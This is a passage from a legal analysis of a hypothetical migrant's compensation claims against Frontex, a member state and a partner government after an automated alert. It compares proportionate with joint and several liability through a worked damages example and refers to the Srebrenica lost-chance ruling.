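| Guards | Beat Amina | Everything | Criminal law on torture | The International Criminal Court or a national court with jurisdiction | Identifying and arresting them |

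Amina's best claim for compensation is against Frontex, although others did far more to harm her. Frontex can pay, she can bring her claim against it in a court that will hear it, and it probably has the records. Under the AI Act, however, the program's logs may be deleted after six months, while she is still in detention. A decision log kept for longer would help her more than any duty on the software supplier, because the important decision was made ten minutes after the program had finished running.

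Her claim against the member state depends almost entirely on where she brings it. The UN committee might find that she had depended on the rescue centre, as in *A.S.*, although she had not called it herself. The Strasbourg court would probably declare the case inadmissible. She cannot expect both bodies to examine the same complaint, so her lawyer would have to choose between them, and only the court can order the state to pay her.

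### What the victim recovers

Suppose both European claims succeed anyway, and the judges value Amina's loss at 100,000 euros. They assign 70 per cent of the fault to the partner government, 20 per cent to Frontex and 10 per cent to the member state, and treat every other contribution as negligible. The partner government pays nothing. Under joint and several liability, Amina collects the whole sum from Frontex.

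| Result in euros | Proportionate shares | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Amina receives from Frontex | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Amina receives from the member state | 10,000 | 0 |
| Amina receives in total | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Frontex's final cost | 20,000 | 90,000, after the member state repays 10,000 |
| Member state's final cost | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Who bears the partner's unpaid 70,000 | Amina | Frontex |

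If Amina can sue only Frontex, she receives 20,000 euros under proportionate shares and 100,000 under joint and several liability. The partner's 70,000 euros goes unpaid under both rules, but Amina bears that loss under proportionate shares and Frontex bears it under joint and several liability.

Frontex would object to paying nine tenths of the damages when it bore only a fifth of the fault. Judges could reduce its burden by dividing the partner's unpaid share between Frontex and the member state in proportion to their fault. Frontex would then pay about 66,700 euros and the member state about 33,300, and Amina would still receive everything. Some American states limit joint liability to defendants with a large share of the fault, often half or more. A similar limit would benefit Frontex but leave Amina with 30,000 euros, since both European contributors' shares are far below it.

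The loss may also be divisible. Suppose 60,000 euros of it is for the detention and 40,000 for the beatings, and the judges connect the alert only with the detention. Amina then receives 60,000 euros under joint and several liability or 18,000 under proportionate shares, and under either rule nobody in Europe pays for the beatings.

The Dutch Supreme Court took a different approach in its 2019 ruling on Srebrenica. It held that the Netherlands had denied the male refugees in a UN compound a 10 per cent chance of escaping the Bosnian Serbs, and that it owed compensation on that basis. Under this approach, if the merchant ship had had a 60 per cent chance of reaching Amina first, Frontex would owe her 60,000 euros. The judges would need to know where the ship was, how fast it could go and whether its captain would have taken her to Europe, but they would not need to compare Frontex's fault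 with that of the partner government.

The size of the award may also affect whether Amina wins. Judges may demand more evidence before ruling against Frontex if it would have to pay 100,000 euros rather than 20,000. But Amina would receive five times as much, so if Frontex is the only defendant she can reach, she is better off on average under joint and several liability unless it reduces her chance of winning to less than a fifth of what it would otherwise be.
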